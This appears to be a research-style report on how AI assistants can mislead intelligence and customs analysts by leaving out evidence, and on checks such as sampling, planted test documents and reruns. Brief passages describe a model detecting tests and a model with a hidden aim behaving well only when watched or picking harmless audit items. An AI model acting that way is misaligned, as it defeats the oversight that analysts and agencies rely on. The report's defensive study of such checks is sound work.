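The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and the weights of independent items add up. Compared with people who received a recommendation with an explanation, people who used a system based on these weights made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They were also slightly more likely to ignore the AI when it was right.

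Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 online workers check factual claims with the help of either ChatGPT's explanations or search results. People worked faster with the explanations, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. This over-reliance fell when ChatGPT gave arguments both for and against a claim. Presenting both sides therefore seems to undo some of the harm from a one-sided explanation, but people who read both arguments were no more accurate overall than people who read the search results.

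Evaluative AI protects analysts from an assistant's ranking of hypotheses better than from its omissions. The formula compares a hypothesis with its alternatives, so the result depends on which alternatives the system includes. With the earlier freight figures, the run of wrong weights and codes has a likelihood ratio of 2.8 in favour of weapons smuggling when the alternatives are duty evasion and lawful trade. If the system considers only lawful trade, the ratio is 6. The analyst would see the higher ratio beside a genuine record and have no way to tell that the system had left out duty evasion.

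An analyst who chooses which explanations to ask about may choose too few. *Intent Graph* (Yang and Barrett, 2026) describes a possible compromise, in which an AI breaks a vague question into more specific ones and displays them as a branching diagram. The analyst can then go back to a branch or challenge the assumptions behind it. The project has a plan for a user study but no results yet. Such a diagram could help the customs analyst notice that nobody had followed up the tariffs, provided the AI had included a branch for them.

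### Appointing a devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured conclusion, whatever they believe. An office could give the customs analyst's draft to a colleague and ask them to spend an hour making the best case that the company isn't smuggling weapons. Unlike the debaters in an AI debate, the advocate may be able to draw on experience or records that the assistant didn't use.

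Assigning someone to argue the other side seems to work less well than real disagreement. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people produced more original thoughts after hearing from someone who sincerely disagreed with them than after hearing from a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for their existing view. In a 2002 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups searched for information in a more balanced way when their members really disagreed, and appointing a devil's advocate helped less. An office would therefore do better to pair two analysts who reached different estimates on their own than to appoint a devil's advocate. This is another reason for analysts to record their estimates before anyone sees the assistant's.

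In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested this idea by giving groups an AI recommendation and having a language model play devil's advocate. When the model argued against the recommendation, it showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI more appropriately, usually without adding much to their workload. The same year, Omer Reingold and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI's judgment after reading a second model's opposing explanation, without becoming less accurate overall. Neither experiment involved intelligence analysts or a large archive, where an AI devil's advocate might miss the same document as the assistant it was criticising.

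*Treadstone* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a less formal system, in which people and AI agents post findings to a shared feed, like a social network's, and can attach evidence against each other's claims. Users said the system encouraged collaboration and left them in control of the analysis. Their feedback is weak evidence of whether the objections were good.

Deadlines can also lead analysts to dismiss good objections, such as an excellent argument for duty evasion that reaches a customs analyst an hour before a report is due. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) gave 13 data analysts suggestions for other ways to analyse a dataset on football referees. A hidden researcher, helped by a language model, chose the suggestions and their timing. Whether the analysts found a suggestion helpful depended on when it arrived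 and what they already knew. They also tended to care about speed and finishing the task, while the suggestions were meant to make the work more thorough.

### Training and warnings

General warnings are the easiest remedy to provide but among the weakest. People warned beforehand that autocomplete suggestions could be biased were influenced just as much as people who weren't warned, and the doctors in Pakistan followed deliberately planted errors despite 20 hours of AI training. Specific prompts work better. Brenner and colleagues removed most of the bias by asking students to consider how strong the missing arguments were. An assistant could show a similar question before an analyst submits a report, such as "What would you expect to find if the company were only evading duty?" Analysts would probably start to click past it if the same wording appeared every day.

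Training that includes practice has a better record than ACH. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Carey Morewedge and others in which people played one session of a video game that measured their confirmation bias, explained it and gave them feedback on their answers. The players were still less biased at least two months later. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) describes teaching 43 analysts to break a probability problem into a tree of cases. The share who consistently chose the option they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the training to 83% afterwards.

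The technique is easy to use on the freight case. Out of 100 similar companies, suspicious records turn up at 6 of the 10 smugglers, 12 of the 20 duty evaders and 7 of the 70 lawful firms. An analyst can work out on paper that 6 of the 25 companies with suspicious records are smugglers, the same 24% that Bayes' rule gave earlier. A tree with no branch for duty evasion would still make smuggling look too likely.

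Neither of those courses involved an AI assistant. The closest evidence is a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated system that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the system make mistakes during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not always thoroughly enough. An agency could train analysts in the same way on old cases where the assistant left out the right explanation. The analysts would write a conclusion from its output, then open the full file and see what they had missed. The training would take a few hours per analyst and require a set of solved cases, which the agency would have to keep replacing as the assistant changed.

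## What can be checked when the analyst cannot open the data?

After a training exercise on an old case, an analyst can open the full file and see what the assistant left out. In a live case, much of the file may stay closed to the analyst, and then the agency has to build checks into the software or find somebody with access to carry them out. Most assistants already provide citations, but an analyst can't find an omission by checking them.

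### Citations and provenance

A citation links a statement to the document it came from. If the assistant writes that the freight company's customer shares an address with an arms maker's old supplier, the analyst, or a colleague with the right clearance, can open the company registration and confirm it. Checking citations catches invented claims and misreadings. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences the engines generated. Current systems probably do better, but even perfect citations cover only the documents that the assistant chose to show.

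Yifan Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when these came with citations, even random ones. Trust was lower when people checked the citations, but an analyst who can't open the documents can't do this.

A full provenance record adds the processing steps, which can show, for example, that several reports reprint one story. To help analysts spot omissions, it also has to list the documents that the search returned but the model didn't open, those the model opened but didn't use, and the explanations it drafted and dropped. The search software should write this log automatically, because a language model's account of what it did can be wrong.

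The Cipher Brief proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable, auditable log of the analysis. That would preserve much that agencies now lose, but a reviewer could still miss evidence that the model never received. Suppose the search ranked 100,000 documents and passed the top 200 to the model, and the port engineer's note about the faulty scale came 40,000th. The log would show where the search stopped, but it would give a reviewer no reason to look at that note.

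### How analysts check an AI's work

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professional analysts check an AI's analyses of real datasets. The analysts could see the AI's code, its plain-language explanation, summary charts, and tables of the data at each intermediate step. They often began by working out what the AI had done. Once they noticed a problem, they checked whether the resulting data made sense. They also moved between the procedure and the data, using each to understand the other.

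In one of the paper's examples, a seller asks how many items bought in November came back. The AI answers five, the number of units returned, but the seller wanted the number of different products, which is two. The AI's explanation sounds reasonable, but the mistake is much easier to see in the table of returned orders.

An analyst who can't open the data doesn't have that table. The customs analyst might read that the assistant "counted the wrong weights" without realising that it counted each container separately, turning one bad shipment of 30 containers into 30 discrepancies. The software could help by running the same steps on a few invented records that anyone may see. This would expose a counting error but not a missing document. The study provides little evidence about missing documents either, since its participants were checking calculations on a dataset they already had. It was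 also qualitative, so it is better evidence of how people check than of how many errors they catch.

### Sampling what the assistant did not show

The most direct check on omission is to draw items at random from those the assistant didn't show and have a cleared reviewer read them. Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, in large US lawsuits. After software sorts millions of documents by relevance, they sample the ones it rejected. In a 2018 price-fixing case about chicken, the court's protocol had an expert review 2,000 documents that the software had excluded, mixed with others it had kept, without being told which were which.

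Suppose a reviewer reads 60 unshown items from the freight archive and none contradicts the case for smuggling. If a share p of all the unshown items contradicts it, the probability of drawing 60 that don't is

(1 − p)^60

At p = 5%, this is 4.6%, so a clean sample would be quite a surprise. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

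The 95% limit is about three divided by the number of items read. The 95% means that the method sets the limit too low in at most one sample in 20. The probability that this particular archive is below the limit also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand.

In a large archive, a limit of 5% can still allow thousands of items. The next table is for a hypothetical archive with 100,000 unshown items that each take two minutes to read.

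| Items read, none contradicting | Upper limit on the contradicting share | Contradicting items that could remain | Chance of having read one particular document | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 4,900 | 0.06% | 2 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 990 | 0.3% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 | 3% | 100 hours |

If the engineer's note is the only document that could clear the company, a sample of 60 will miss it 99.94% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewer would have to read 95,000 items, which would take more than 3,000 hours.

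Sampling is much better at exposing a one-sided selection. In the archive of 40 items, the assistant showed five suspicious ones, which leaves 15 suspicious and 20 reassuring. A reviewer who picks three of those 35 at random has a 93% chance of finding at least one reassuring item. A random sample of ten would contain about six reassuring items on average, and the analyst would know that the five on the screen were not typical.

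An agency can improve its chances of finding a rare document by sampling some parts of the archive more heavily. Suppose 2,000 documents concern the two ports and their equipment, including the engineer's note. Reading a random 300 of these gives a 15% chance of finding the note, compared with 0.3% for a random 300 from the whole archive. But the agency can only target these documents if someone already suspects the equipment, so part of the sample should still come from the whole archive.

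The reviewer can also read a contradicting item without recognising it. One goods code with a low tariff looks like a clerical error, and only the pattern across many codes suggests duty evasion. If the reviewer recognises 80% of contradicting items, the limit for a clean sample of 60 rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. Giving the reviewer the full list of explanations would help. So would mixing in some unlabelled items that the assistant did show, so that the assistant's choices don't influence the reviewer's.

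A deliberately biased assistant could pick harmless items if it chose its own audit sample, so the agency should finalize the list of items first and then draw from it with random numbers that neither the assistant nor its supplier controls. Even then, the sample cannot include records that never entered the archive.

### Test cases with a known answer

An agency can also test for omissions by planting material that the assistant should report. Airports test security screeners this way, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether the screeners notice. The agency could add an invented engineer's note to a copy of an old archive, ask the assistant about the company and see whether the note appears in the answer. It should use a copy so that the invented note can't end up in a real report.

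It takes many successes to show that an assistant is reliable. If it finds all 20 planted documents, the upper limit on its miss rate is still 14%. If 60 are planted and it finds them all, the limit is 4.9%. Both limits come from the same formula as for the sample.

Planted documents can also help estimate how many real ones the assistant missed. Suppose it finds 12 of 20 planted documents that contradict the smuggling case, a rate of 60%, along with six real ones. The archive then probably contains about ten real ones, of which the assistant missed about four. This assumes that the planted documents are as hard to find as the real ones, which is doubtful. Someone writing a test document tends to state the point clearly, while a real engineer might write "E3 high again, see Tuesday".

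Whole cases are more useful for testing which hypotheses the assistant offers. The agency can take solved cases, remove the conclusions and count how often the assistant lists the true explanation. It can also make two versions of a file that differ in one respect. In one version the freight company's wrong codes carry lower tariffs, and in the other they avoid export controls. If the assistant puts weapons smuggling first both times, it isn't using the codes properly.

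Famous cases make poor tests because the model's training data may include the outcome. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell records of tests from records of real use. This ability matters most for deliberate steering, since a model with a hidden aim could behave well whenever its task looked like a test. A search tool that ranks maintenance notes too low by mistake will do so in tests and in real use.

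### Counting what the search rejected

Beside each connection path, the software could print how many names and paths it tried. For the freight company, it might report that it compared 50 watchlist names, showed three of the 1,240 paths it found, and showed three of the eleven explanations it drafted. It should also name the eight explanations it dropped, because one of them may be duty evasion.

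Such counts can mislead. If most of the 1,240 paths run through the same registration agent, they amount to one weak connection. "Searched two million documents" sounds thorough even if every query was about weapons, so the report should also include the queries.

The comparison with similar innocent companies also works without anyone reading the records. The software can pair the arms broker with randomly chosen lawful freight companies that have about as many links as the suspect, and run the same search on each pair. It can then show the analyst only how many pairs have a path at least as strong as the suspect's.

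A variation would test the story the assistant tells about the path. In 2009, Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed hiding a chart of real data among 19 charts of random data. Someone who has never seen the real chart has a one-in-20 chance of picking it out by luck, so a correct pick suggests the data contain a real pattern. An agency could have the assistant write 20 summaries with the names removed, one linking the broker to the suspect and 19 linking him to cleared freight companies. If colleagues can't tell which summary is about the suspect, the assistant can evidently make cleared companies sound just as sinister. This adaptation still needs testing.

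### Running the question again

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so asking the same question again is an easy way to find missing explanations. If a model lists duty evasion in 30% of runs, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing it at least once. If it does so in only 2% of runs, the chance is 18%, and if it never does, more runs won't help.

The analyst should keep every explanation that appears in any run. Taking only the most common answer would discard duty evasion when only a few runs had suggested it. The analyst should also decide the number of runs in advance, because stopping at the first answer they like is another way of choosing evidence. Some runs should use different wording, such as asking for signs that the company trades lawfully.

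A second model helps if it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose each model misses a decisive document 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. If half of each model's misses come from a shared search tool and the rest are independent, both miss it about 11% of the time. If all the misses come from that tool, both miss it 20% of the time, the same as one model alone.

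Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and the more accurate models made especially similar errors. Agreement between two assistants is therefore fairly weak evidence that both are right. As with AI debates, disagreement can still help identify cases for a cleared reviewer to check.

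### Showing how other choices change the conclusion

When a conclusion depends on judgment calls, statisticians can run a multiverse analysis, repeating the analysis with every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. Such choices can change the conclusion. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

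In the freight case, the assistant could count wrong weights per shipment or per tonne, compare the company with the whole port or with other exporters of machine parts, use two years of records or five, and include or leave out the east quay. These choices give 16 versions of the analysis. If the company looks unusual in all eight versions that include the east quay but in only one of the eight that leave it out, the total of nine out of 16 makes the results look evenly split. Grouping the results by choice shows that the finding depends almost entirely on the east quay, and the analyst can ask someone with access to look up the maintenance records for that quay's scale.

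The share of versions that point to smuggling is not the probability of smuggling, because some choices are better than others, and a designer could add weak versions that support either conclusion. The number of versions also grows quickly. Ten choices with two options each make 1,024, too many to read without a good display.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to open-ended questions. Its system writes out the decisions behind a language model's answer and arranges them as a tree. For the question "Should we fear death?", an early decision is whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. The user picks an option, follows it to an answer, and can go back and try another. The system also checks each decision for missing options and adds any it finds. In the freight case, an early decision might be whether the company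 knew its weights were wrong.

Fifteen people tried the system on philosophy, poetry and the annotation of AI behaviour, and said it helped them see the decisions that led to an answer. This doesn't show that analysts would reach the truth more often, because the benefit is self-reported and most of the questions have no correct answer. An AI also does the check for missing options, and it could overlook duty evasion both when it builds the tree and when it inspects the tree. Ye and colleagues set up the system with an expert in each field, so a customs office would presumably need an experienced fraud investigator.

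### Keeping the data secret during a check

Many of these checks require a person or program to process records that the analyst is not allowed to see. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general aim as allowing the desired uses of information while preventing misuse. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents. The paper divides the problem into five parts, which are applied here to a random sample of messages from the phones in the freight case.

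| Part | What it means | In the freight case |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process data without seeing it | The analyst never reads the messages |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the data | The reviewer reports only how many of the 60 messages contradict the case |
| Input verification | The data comes from the right source | A digital signature ties each message to a seized phone |
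| Output verification | The result comes from the agreed process | A second reviewer repeats part of the count |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | The customs office and a judge must both approve a wider search |

The simplest arrangement is a trusted intermediary, such as the cleared reviewer. British courts have long used one in cases involving secret evidence. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see the evidence on behalf of a person who can't, but afterwards may generally not discuss the case with that person. A reviewer who found a message about the faulty scale could be similarly restricted. They might be allowed to report that one item contradicts the case but not which one, leaving the analyst with little idea what to do next.

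A fact is often hard to believe without other facts that have to stay secret, which Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem. They also note that anyone who receives a copy of the data can reuse it, and that anyone who oversees its use could misuse it too and therefore needs oversight.

Cryptography can sometimes replace the intermediary. Suppose customs, the police and an intelligence service want to know how many documents they hold in total that contradict the smuggling case, without revealing their separate counts. Customs has three, the police have five and the service has none. Each splits its count into three random-looking numbers, chosen so that the last two digits of their sum give the count. Customs uses 40, 80 and 83, which add up to 203, so the last two digits are 03. The police use 12, 61 and 32, and the service uses 55, 27 and 18.

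Each organisation keeps one of its numbers and sends one to each of the others. The first then holds 40, 12 and 55, and announces the last two digits of their sum, 07. The second announces 68 and the third 33. These add up to 108, and the last two digits give the answer, eight. No organisation has learned how many documents each of the other two has.

Methods of this kind can in theory carry out any calculation on hidden data, although Trask and colleagues note that some need a lot of computation and others need many messages. They guarantee that the sum is right, given the counts, but not that the police searched properly, recognised a contradicting document when they saw one, or reported the true number.

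Protecting every document also conflicts directly with finding a decisive one. Differential privacy, an established technique for output privacy, adds random noise to a result so that the same result would be almost as likely with any one record removed. The designer sets a number, ε, and the presence of a particular record can then change the likelihood of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 1.65 when ε is 0.5. An analyst who thinks it 50% likely that the engineer's note exists could then reach 62% at most, whatever the check's result. The same noise would hardly affect an estimate that half of a large archive is reassuring, so the technique suits checks for one-sided selection but is nearly useless for finding the note.

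A language model could serve as the intermediary instead, an arrangement the security expert Schneier discussed in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* in March 2025. Two parties agree on a model and test it until they are satisfied. The model then reads both parties' data and answers one question, and the parties delete the model. Such a model could read all 100,000 unshown items instead of 60. Schneier called the idea "mostly science fiction". Models are far more capable now, but the parties would also need proof that the model they tested was the one that ran, and that no copy of the data survived. If the analyst worries that an AI may have overlooked something, a second AI that nobody can inspect needs testing with planted documents as much as the first.

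### What agencies require and recommend

US intelligence agencies have to follow ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which requires reports to assess plausible alternative hypotheses and acknowledge significant contrary information. Reports should also describe the quality and completeness of their sources, address critical gaps, and explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong. Agencies must regularly review their reports against these standards.

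These requirements are sensible, but an analyst can formally meet them with material that the assistant chose. A report could assess weapons smuggling and lawful trade, mention a few reassuring invoices and pass the review without mentioning duty evasion. The directive also exempts purely law enforcement information, so it might not cover the freight case.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a companion directive to ICD 203, covers citations. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. Both help readers trace what a report used. Neither that directive nor ICD 203 was written with AI assistants in mind, and the Belfer Center (2024) suggested that it may be time to re-examine ICD 203 for that reason.

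The main published directive on AI in US intelligence is ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected changes in performance, register each model and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. Staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's recommendations. Recipients should learn, for example from a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it. Such a notice could have helped the officers who read the report on the Chinese ship, though it isn't clear that the directive covered that report.

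Most of ICD 505, the AI directive, doesn't apply to unmodified AI that anyone can use free of charge, such as a public chatbot. It also leaves analytic bias entirely to ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, which doesn't mention AI. An assistant that consistently leaves out innocent explanations could therefore satisfy ICD 505's rules on provenance and auditing, and under ICD 203 it would be up to the analyst to notice the omission.

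ICD 505 took its minimum rules for managing risk from the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced in June. The new memorandum ordered a governance policy within 90 days and standard methods for testing and evaluation within 120, so both were due by the end of October. It provides for a classified annex and for publishing the test methods only where appropriate, so outsiders may never learn whether those methods test for omission.

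The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could stop a supplier from quietly altering how an assistant ranks evidence, but it would not address any bias the assistant already had when the agency bought it.

Congress has imposed some duties that a presidential memorandum can't repeal. The statute reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* requires intelligence agencies' AI policies to cover audit documentation and testing for weaknesses, and requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards according to risk.

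British guidance is mostly advice. The Dstl guide, for example, suggests ways to design AI around how analysts work. A 2024 report by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, written for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence assessment. Accreditation would examine a system's robustness, security, transparency and known biases. This would help in choosing an assistant, but it can't show an analyst what the assistant left out of a particular case.

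Proposals from inside the US intelligence community in 2026 go further in some respects. Reports would separate the AI's contributions from the analyst's and describe the prompts, so a reviewer could rerun the question in neutral words. The proposals also call for combining several models with human judgment and for preserving dissent and alternative analysis. They would add audit logs, as well as reviews of cases where AI led to a mistake, though these reviews would cover only mistakes that someone had noticed.

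| Check | In the published US rules? | In the 2026 proposals? |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and traceable data | Yes | Yes, with prompts and the AI's contributions |
| Random sample of unshown items | No | No |
| Test cases with known answers | General testing, with no specific test for omissions | Validation steps, without details |
| Count of rejected explanations and paths | No | No, though audit logs might contain it |
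| Comparison with random pairs | No | No |
| Reruns or a second model | No | Several models |
| Conclusions under other choices | Partly, for key assumptions | Partly, through alternative analysis |

An agency could add most of the missing checks without new legal authority, because ICD 505 already requires periodic audits and leaves their content largely to each agency. In each of 20 cases a year, for example, auditors could sample 60 items that the assistant didn't show the analyst. At two minutes an item, this would take a cleared reviewer 40 hours a year. The technical side may be harder, because auditors can't draw this sample if the assistant doesn't record which items it searched.
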